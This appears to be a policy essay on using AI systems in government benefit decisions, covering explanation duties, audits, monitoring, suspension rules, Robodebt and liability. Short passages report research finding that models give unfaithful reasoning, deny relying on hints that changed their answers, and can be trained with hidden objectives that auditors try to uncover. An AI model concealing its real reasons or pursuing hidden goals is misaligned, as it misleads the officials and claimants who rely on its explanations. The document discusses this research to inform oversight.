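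Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models, without giving any hints, whether one thing was bigger or earlier than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. Some models answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of question pairs, but the best models did it in well under 1%.

METR also reported more encouraging results in 2025. When a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing to use it, the reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used it. Reasoning therefore seems most likely to omit simple influences, which is a problem for waivers because spelling and politeness are simple.

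Asking the model directly why it made a decision may not reveal its actual reasons. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden found that models denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers. OpenAI found that its Astra model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, which suggests that newer models won't necessarily be more candid.

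None of these experiments measured how often a system's reasons disclose what changed its recommendation on a waiver letter, but an agency can measure this for its own system. In the earlier example of paired files, rewriting the letters in broken English changed 30 of 500 recommendations. Testers could read the reasons given for those 30 and count how many mention the claimant's English. If almost none do, the agency shouldn't rely on the system's reasons to reveal other causes.

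#### Officials rationalise too

People are often wrong about their own reasons. Caputo cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and none mentioned the position of the stockings. Caputo concludes that written reasons hold experts accountable for what they say they did, which may differ from what they actually did.

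Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), American courts have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision. They review the reasons on record instead, and under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) they can uphold an agency's action only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. In that case, the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission relied on earlier court decisions about fairness, but the Supreme Court found that these didn't support the refusal. The Commission then reached the same result using its own expertise, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

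*Chenery* stops an agency's lawyers from inventing a better justification once someone sues. It offers less protection when a language model recommends a refusal, because the model can produce a justification within seconds. That justification would be early enough to satisfy a court, even though the model might have written an equally good one for the opposite result.

The reasons a model writes for its recommendation can be a good justification, because anyone can check whether the documents and the law support them. They are, however, an unreliable account of what caused the recommendation. An official who only signs the reasons adds nothing, but one who reads the file, agrees with them and would defend them herself has made them her own.

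DOGE's grant cancellations show that a government can't easily disown a model's reasons. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE's staff had no statutory authority to choose which grants to cancel. The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided "context". According to Ascher, the court took this to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and held that the classifications were the government's own. ChatGPT's rationales made the discrimination unusually easy to prove. For example, one book lost its grant because it "explores a Black-led project". A more careful prompt might have produced the same cancellations with reasons that looked lawful.

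An agency can check a system's reasons more thoroughly than an official's, because testers can rerun the system. Caputo suggests that each explanation should cite specific evidence, and that the agency should check those citations and test claims about what mattered to the decision against the system's behaviour in similar cases.

### How much explanation fair procedure requires

The main American test of fair procedure comes from another Social Security case. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a mistake and how much a hearing would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It ruled against him, largely because it thought written medical evidence was reliable enough. The dissenting justices pointed out that the family had lost its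 home and furniture and was sleeping in one bed.

Caputo applies this test to individual explanations, which help claimants notice the agency's mistakes and focus their appeals. In an invented example, giving specific reasons costs $20 per letter and helps correct two more wrong refusals for every 100 letters, each worth $3,000 to the claimant. The average benefit of $60 per letter justifies the cost. If a model can draft the explanations for $1, the agency has even less excuse for a vague letter. But the Court also wrote that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An agency could use that sentence to defend a system that is accurate overall but bad at reading broken English.

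In Houston, the school district used software from a private company, SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept the software secret. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, even with more access than an ordinary teacher had. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He thought the proper remedy was to overturn the policy without making SAS reveal its trade secrets. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

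France's Constitutional Council accepted more secrecy in a dispute over Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions. A students' union challenged a law under which only rejected applicants could ask how a university had assessed them. *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) upheld this limit because it protected the independence of the committees that assessed applicants. The judges also noted that applicants knew the general criteria in advance and that no university could rely on an algorithm alone. But they held that denying everyone else any information after admissions had closed would be disproportionate, so each university must then publish its criteria and report how far it used algorithms.

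Publishing after decisions are made lets researchers and next year's applicants find problems, though too late to help this year's applicants. The argument from committee secrecy is weak where a committee has too many applications to read, since there may be little deliberation to protect. A benefits agency has no annual closing date, so it would have to publish at regular intervals.

The most detailed European ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The company that did the check told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought the customer needed the formula, the value given to each of her characteristics, and a list of other people's scores to check her own.

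According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the court requires a credit-scoring company to describe the "procedure and principles" well enough for a customer to understand which of her data it used. A complicated formula is not enough. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which shows how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests.

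The EU judges were addressing the customer's need for an explanation she could understand and act on. The Vienna expert was addressing how to check whether such an explanation is true, which nobody can do without access to the details behind it. If the widow is refused a waiver, she should get the plain explanation, and an expert acting for her should be able to run altered versions of her file through the system.

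### Caputo's dossier

Caputo proposes to add a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record whenever an agency relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. Courts and claimants could then see how the agency had checked the system. High-stakes uses would need more documentation than low-stakes ones such as sorting the post. Each of the proposal's nine elements leaves something out when applied to waivers.

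| Element | What the agency records | What it may miss in waiver work |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, scope and role | What the system does, and whether officials use their freedom to overrule it | Whether officials read the file first |
| Data | Where the training and case data come from, and known gaps | Training text that the vendor won't describe |
| Performance | Error rates, including rates for different groups | Errors in contested claims that have no agreed answer |
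| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail, and what the agency did about the results | Faults that nobody thought to look for |
| Monitoring plan | How staff will notice worsening results, and what triggers a review | Wrong refusals that nobody appeals |
| Explanations | What the agency can reconstruct about a decision, and the limits of the method | Influences that the stated reasons omit |
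| Change log | Retraining and other changes, with reasons | Updates that the vendor doesn't announce |
| Governance | Who owns the system, may change it and handles problems | Whether that person understands it |
| Procurement | Audit rights, access to data and secrecy terms | Whatever the contract keeps from the agency |

Caputo also wants certain updates to trigger a new explanation to the public.

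The Dossier supports a new standard of court review that Caputo calls "deference to audit". Courts would check whether the agency had completed the Dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. If so, they would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by asserting only that AI is untrustworthy. Caputo doesn't want courts to rely on agencies' explanations of AI outputs, because a plausible explanation doesn't show that a system works.

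This would give agencies a good reason to test their systems, but it could also produce a lot of paperwork. Caputo answers that an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions, so oversight should cost less per decision as systems spread. He concedes that the proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the systems' complexity.

#### Who audits the auditors

Caputo would combine auditors inside each agency, outside auditors such as inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the most important systems. He admits that internal auditors may share their colleagues' blind spots and that the outside bodies need more technical staff.

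Independence may be harder to secure than expertise. A central office in the White House would answer to the president who has told agencies to adopt AI faster. Inspectors general are also vulnerable, since Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office is a safer choice because it works for Congress.

Auditors can also be tested on systems with known faults. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. A single experiment with one planted fault is limited evidence, but it suggests that a waiver agency should ask what access its auditors had before trusting a report that finds no faults.

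#### Whether an audit should defeat a claim

Suppose an audit correctly finds that 2% of an agency's 10,000 refusals are wrong, which means the agency refused 200 people with good claims. If half of them appeal, along with 5% of the 9,800 people whom the agency rightly refused, 100 of the 590 appeals are good. That is about one in six, but a judge who relied on the audit's error rate might assume it was one in fifty.

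A passed audit should therefore count as evidence that the system generally works, but carry little or no weight on whether this widow relied on her benefits. Similarly, Caputo limits the presumption to the technical parts of a decision. But those parts are hard to separate from the rest when a model both reads her letter and judges what it proves. The safer rule is for an official or judge hearing her appeal to look at her evidence afresh, whatever the audit found.

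The presumption is also unfair if claimants can't afford to rebut it. A teachers' union could hire an expert to examine the Houston scores, but a widow who owes $4,000 can't. Group claims or public funding for independent experts would help.

#### What trade secrecy hides

When a vendor claims secrecy, Caputo would have courts examine the material confidentially and share it with the challengers' experts where appropriate. He thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions about people's rights.

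Confidential disclosure works well when the vendor has a formula, as SAS did, but a language model's vendor has no document that sets out how the model judges reliance. Experts mainly need permission to test the exact version that handled the claim, so the agency must secure this permission in the contract and keep that version available. Agencies may know little about what they have bought. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that SweetREX, a government tool for finding regulations to repeal, runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government is unlikely to know fully how the model was trained.

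### The dispute over AI-written regulations

Agencies also owe the public reasons when they make rules. They normally publish a proposal, invite comments, and explain the final rule in a preamble that courts can review. The process is slow. In Caputo's example, it took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number in an air-quality standard.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He typed in keywords and it produced what looked like a proposed rule, although one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself was missing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he told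 colleagues, according to meeting notes. "We're flooding the zone." A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule.

Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left to catch the mistakes.

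Other agencies are using AI for parts of rulemaking. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts documents, and predicts that such uses will outlast the current administration. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses public comments with generative AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand, Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*.

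Skerry (2026), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, thinks the government shouldn't use AI in rulemaking at all. That seems too strict for sorting comments, if staff check samples. The case against letting AI choose the policy is much stronger. American courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that they often look closely for errors of fact and logic. DOGE proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule. Another post on Notice & Comment argues that an agency that reviews repeals this way has abandoned its duties to deliberate and explain.

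A court can act on that argument only if someone can show how the agency used AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) includes an abstract by the law professor Bridget Dooling, who points out that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rules and that readers can't reliably detect it. Courts also presume that officials did their work properly unless there is evidence that they didn't. Dooling thinks this secrecy might have been acceptable when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their rules.

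Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that the law may already require agencies to disclose their use of AI, because they must reveal the important facts behind a proposal and explain the assumptions in any computer model they use. His organisation, Governing for Impact, submitted a comment asking the government's personnel agency which AI product it had used for a proposed rule, what prompts staff had entered, what the AI had produced and how staff had checked it. Ascher accepts that the duty may not cover every use of AI.

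Disclosure matters most where a system selects options, weighs evidence or summarises comments. Readers can check a preamble's arguments against the evidence no matter who drafted the text, and lobbyists sometimes supplied regulatory language long before language models existed. But if a system dropped an important objection while summarising 700,000 comments, a well-written preamble would not reveal the omission. In the humanities case, the grant recipients had DOGE's prompts and ChatGPT's answers, whereas people who challenge a regulation usually have only the record that the agency compiled.

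## Monitoring, changing and withdrawing the delegation

When an agency authorises a waiver system, it relies on evidence about one version of the system and one mix of claims. The 3,000 clean trials in the earlier example put an upper bound of about 0.1% on that version's failure rate. If the vendor then updates the model, those trials still suggest that the new version is probably decent, but nobody can estimate its failure rate without testing again. The agency's permission should therefore name a version and lapse when the version changes.

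In October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised official statements about trials and consultations for a tool that decides how much home care older people get. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, the statements gave the impression that this work had covered the current tool, when it had covered only early versions under previous legislation. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the tool a "rules-based algorithm", so it doesn't learn, but the problem is the same for systems that do.

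Aged Care Guide reports that the government never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. The government also removed assessors' power to override the results, and did not consult care providers or consumer advocates before doing so. Reviewers have since changed 132 decisions and confirmed 92. People who ask for a review aren't a fair sample, but changes to more than half of the reviewed decisions should have caused concern. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* explains that the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm was clinically sound, but found that the department had made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

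### Four kinds of change

The cases a system judges can change while the system stays the same, which engineers call drift. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic that then has to judge people with long COVID. The system itself changes when a vendor retrains it. Agency staff can also change its instructions or tools, for example by adding a sentence about missing documents or connecting it to a search engine. Even small changes like these can alter as many outcomes as retraining. Applicants also adapt to the system. If it favours fluent letters and claimants start writing theirs with a chatbot, more claims will be granted even though the claims are no stronger.

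A rising grant rate doesn't show which of these happened. In an invented example, a system grants 60% of claims that come with documents and 20% of those that don't. If half of claimants send documents, it grants 40% overall. The agency then redesigns its form to remind people to send documents, and 65% do. The overall rate rises to 46% (0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 20%) without any change to the system.

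Staff can tell the causes apart by rerunning the same 500 old files every week. If the answers change by more than the model's ordinary randomness, the system, its instructions or its tools have changed, even if the vendor hasn't announced it. If the answers stay the same while live results change, the cases or the applicants have probably changed. Staff can then check whether claimants' finances have changed or only their letters. Old files can't show whether the system is right about new kinds of claim, so officials also have to decide a random sample of current files themselves.

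### Caputo's rule for material changes

Caputo proposes that an agency should owe the public an explanation when an update is material, meaning that it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or who is affected. Four factors guide the judgement:

- **Outcomes:** whether approval rates move by more than a threshold that the agency set in advance, or the distribution across protected groups shifts.
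- **Reasoning:** whether different facts now drive the results. If a model used to rely on work history and now relies on medical evidence, claimants need to know, even if it approves just as many.
- **Populations:** whether the update makes results worse for some group while improving them overall.
- **Architecture:** whether the vendor has replaced the basic design and not merely retrained it.

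For a material change, the agency would update the Dossier (Caputo's audit file on the system), give notice and explain the expected impact, with more detail for bigger changes. This is less work than full notice and comment, the usual process for making a regulation. Caputo compares the trigger for these steps to the "logical outgrowth" test, which requires an agency to invite new comments if nobody could have anticipated the final rule from the proposal.

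The outcome factor is the easiest to apply. The reasoning factor is harder. Caputo suggests comparing the model's internal activity on the same cases before and after retraining, but an agency that rents its model can't do that, and two models may differ internally while relying on the same facts. Testing the model on pairs of files that differ in one fact would usually be better. The agency also depends on its vendor to disclose a change of architecture.

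### An update that raises grants from 40% to 46%

Suppose the vendor offers an update, and the agency runs both versions on the same 1,000 files. The old version recommends 400 waivers and the new one 460. The six-percentage-point rise is a net figure, because some files gained a waiver recommendation and others lost one.

| Invented results for 1,000 files | Old version refused | Old version granted |
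|---|---|---|
| New version refuses | 490 | 50 |
| New version grants | 110 | 350 |

The new version grants 110 waivers that the old one refuses and refuses 50 that the old one grants, so the two disagree about 160 files, not just the net difference of 60. Officials then decide those 160 files without seeing either version's answer. They would grant 90 of the 110 and 40 of the 50, so the new version is right about 100 of the disputed files and the old one about 60. But under the new version, 40 people with good claims would lose waivers that the old one grants, and 30 of them write in broken English.

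The agency needed to retest in any case, and the retest shows that it shouldn't adopt the update for everyone. If it can reliably recognise letters written in broken English, it could have officials handle those and use the new version for the rest.

It should also give notice. At the volume of requests in the Inspector General's audit, a six-point difference would mean nearly 10,000 more waivers a year. If the agency had instead compared live results before and after the update, it would have needed a large sample. With 200 files in each period, a six-point gap would arise by chance more than one time in five. With 1,000 in each, it would arise less than one time in a hundred.

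Whether the agency needs a new rule depends on why the grants rose. If the new version only reads leases and school contracts better, it doesn't. If the new version treats a gym membership as a change for the worse, it contradicts the agency's instructions to staff. The agency could change those instructions without inviting public comment, since they only interpret the regulation. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that courts can't demand notice and comment for such changes. But if the update counts a claimant's poverty in Ohio, where the regulation says finances are "not material", the agency must either block the update or amend the regulation with notice and comment.

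Caputo answers the objection from *Perez* by arguing that changing the standard the system applies in effect amends the rule. This argument is persuasive when officials have to follow the system, but less so when they can freely disagree with it. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether an algorithm that binds the people deciding cases can still count as guidance, which an agency may change without publishing anything. Haim says it is unclear which factors would settle this. An agency that wants to treat its system as guidance should at least be able to show that its officials often depart from the system's output when it is wrong.

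The comparison also showed that the old version had wrongly refused 90 people in every 1,000. The agency should reopen similar past refusals, because otherwise the update will help only people who apply after it.

### Records and rules for stopping

For each file, the agency should record:

- the exact version, instructions and tools in use
- the documents the system received and what it recommended
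- what the official decided, and any result on appeal
- who approved the latest change, and why

Without the version number, staff who find a fault in March can't tell which of February's claimants it affected.

The agency should also decide in advance which results will make it suspend the system, because by the time trouble appears, someone's budget or reputation will depend on keeping it running. The numbers below are invented.

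| What staff check | When to suspend | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly rerun of 500 old files | More than 15 answers change without an announced update | All recommendations |
| Monthly audit of 200 random files | Officials find 10 or more wrong | Recommended refusals |
| Logs of what the system did | One action outside its permissions | Its access to records |
| Appeals | One ruling that the method is unlawful | The method, unless the agency appeals and wins |

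The audit threshold of ten errors a month balances false alarms against missed faults. If the normal error rate is 2%, the audit finds about four errors in a typical month and reaches ten by chance less than one month in a hundred. If the error rate rises to 6%, it reaches ten about three months in four.

It should be easier to stop the system than to restart it. A reviewer who sees something alarming should be able to halt processing of that kind of file the same day, and a senior official outside the team that runs the system should be able to halt the whole system. Restarting should require a written finding that the fault has been fixed, signed by someone who isn't responsible for the backlog. Suspending a waiver system does claimants fairly little harm, since recovery stays paused while they wait. But suspending a system that pays benefits could leave people without rent money, so an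 agency that runs one needs a faster substitute.

### Keeping the ability to decide without the system

A threshold for suspending the system is useless if the agency can't function without the system. In another invented example, an agency receives 3,000 requests a month. An official can finish 100 a month with the system's help and 35 without it, so the agency keeps 30 officials. If the system stops for two months, they fall behind by 3,900 requests. If they can then handle 10% more requests than arrive, they will need 13 months to catch up. A manager who expects such a backlog will be very reluctant to suspend the system.

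The agency would defeat the purpose of buying the system if it kept all 86 officials needed to work without it. But it can have each official it keeps decide some files unaided every week, which preserves their skills and supplies the random sample for the audit. It can also train staff from other offices to help and decide in advance which claims to handle first if the system is withdrawn. It should keep its case files and past decisions on computers it controls, in a format that other software can read. It should also practise working without the system by switching it off for a few days and measuring how much work gets done.

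The interruption may come from the supplier. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, an agency that had planned to use the model would have had to wait or stay with an older one. A dispute between supplier and government can interrupt work more abruptly, as when the Trump administration ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's software. Both decisions concerned safety or military policy and were unrelated to how well any benefits office was running.

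A contract can require months of notice before a supplier retires an old model, but it should let the supplier withdraw a model at once after finding a dangerous fault. The agency will therefore always bear some risk of suddenly losing its model. A second supplier helps only if the agency has already tested that supplier's system on waivers. Caputo recommends that contracts guarantee portability, so that an agency can switch suppliers, and that governments consider developing their own AI for core functions. A cheaper option is to run a model with public parameters on the agency's own computers. No supplier can switch it off, but the agency has to maintain it and find its faults.

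### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a central rule written by officials, not on a learning system. Anyone could check the rule by hand, yet the scheme ran for more than four years.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services checked the income that people on benefits had reported. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's fortnights, and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they hadn't hidden income, in some cases from as far back as 2010–11, and demanded money if they couldn't.

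Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The scheme began as a pilot later that year, and by late 2016 the government was sending about 20,000 notices a week.

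The department paused the scheme in January 2017 in response to public criticism. It used the pause to improve how people experienced the process, but kept averaging. That April the Ombudsman found that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

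Claimants who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous decisions in which the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected averaging. The department addressed the individual debts but did not appeal, so no higher court made a ruling that would bind it in other cases. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. That November the government stopped raising debts based only on averages and conceded in court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid.

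By then the robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Royal Commission's July 2023 finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. It also heard that welfare fraud, which politicians had talked about for years, was tiny.

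Compensating Robodebt's victims took longer than the scheme had lasted. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* describes the 2020 settlement, in which the government agreed to repay more than A$720 million, cancel A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, about A$280 for each of 400,000 people. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of about A$3,800 each. With costs, the second settlement comes to A$548.5 million, bringing the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

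Compensation payments to robodebt victims are due before the end of 2026, and the government plans to exempt them from tax and benefit income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that funded the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

Monitoring for drift would not have helped, because the rule operated the same way in 2019 as in 2015. Lawyers, claimants and tribunal members had all identified the fault, but nothing in Australia forced the department to act on their warnings. If one adverse ruling on the method had obliged it to stop or appeal, a court might have settled the question about two years earlier. A duty to resolve the legal doubt before restarting might have kept the scheme off after January 2017.

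Reform since then has been uneven. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. But the Ombudsman found, in a report on aged care, that the health department had not implemented the recommendations on transparency in automated decisions. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, Australia still had no binding framework for automated decisions in November 2026, although Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, had introduced a bill in September.

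### Who answers for the harm

If a waiver system wrongly refuses the widow and the agency takes the money from her benefits, the first remedy is to cancel the refusal and repay her, which is fairly simple for one person. But if a court finds that the system had no authority to decide, all its decisions are in doubt, including the waivers it granted. Caputo warns that cancelling them all could leave a great many people unsure where they stand, including many the fault didn't affect. Courts could instead leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects the problem, unless the system had systematically refused eligible people. A fair compromise for waivers would be to reopen the refusals and let the grants stand.

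Repayment doesn't compensate the widow for an eviction. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), people had wrongly lost their disability benefits and later got them back. The US Supreme Court refused to let them sue the responsible officials for damages, because Congress had created an elaborate appeals system that didn't include that remedy. She would probably fare no better. Michigan's courts were more generous to people accused by the state's fraud system, but she can't count on that in a federal case.

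Individual officials are rarely held legally responsible. English and Australian law lets a victim sue for misfeasance in public office, but only if the official knew of, or was reckless about, both the unlawfulness of the act and the harm it would cause. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

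The supplier has a contract with the agency but not with the claimant. The agency can insist on terms that make the supplier pay if it changes the model without notice, hides a known fault or ignores an agreed test. Suppliers will resist paying for every bad decision, and they have some reason to, since the agency chose the task and wrote the instructions. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, wants agencies to answer for the AI they buy as well as for their own. This helps claimants, who can find the agency but usually can't find out which company's update caused a refusal. The agency can then recover what it can from the supplier.

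The hardest case is one in which the official followed procedure, the agency ran good tests and the supplier disclosed everything it knew, yet nobody foresaw the system's behaviour. In negligence law, the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. Everyone who buys a learning system now knows that it may have learned a shortcut that makes it refuse valid claims. So an agency that failed to watch for wrong refusals, or carried on after finding them, could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

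Reasonable care would not prevent all harm. A legislature could make the agency compensate people for the remaining harm without proof of fault. The United States has compensated certain vaccine injuries this way since the 1980s, through a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A small charge on every file the system handles could finance a similar fund. However, an agency might then avoid the system and keep using officials who make just as many mistakes, because it pays nothing for theirs. The legislature could address this by requiring compensation for wrongful refusals whether an official or the system recommended them.
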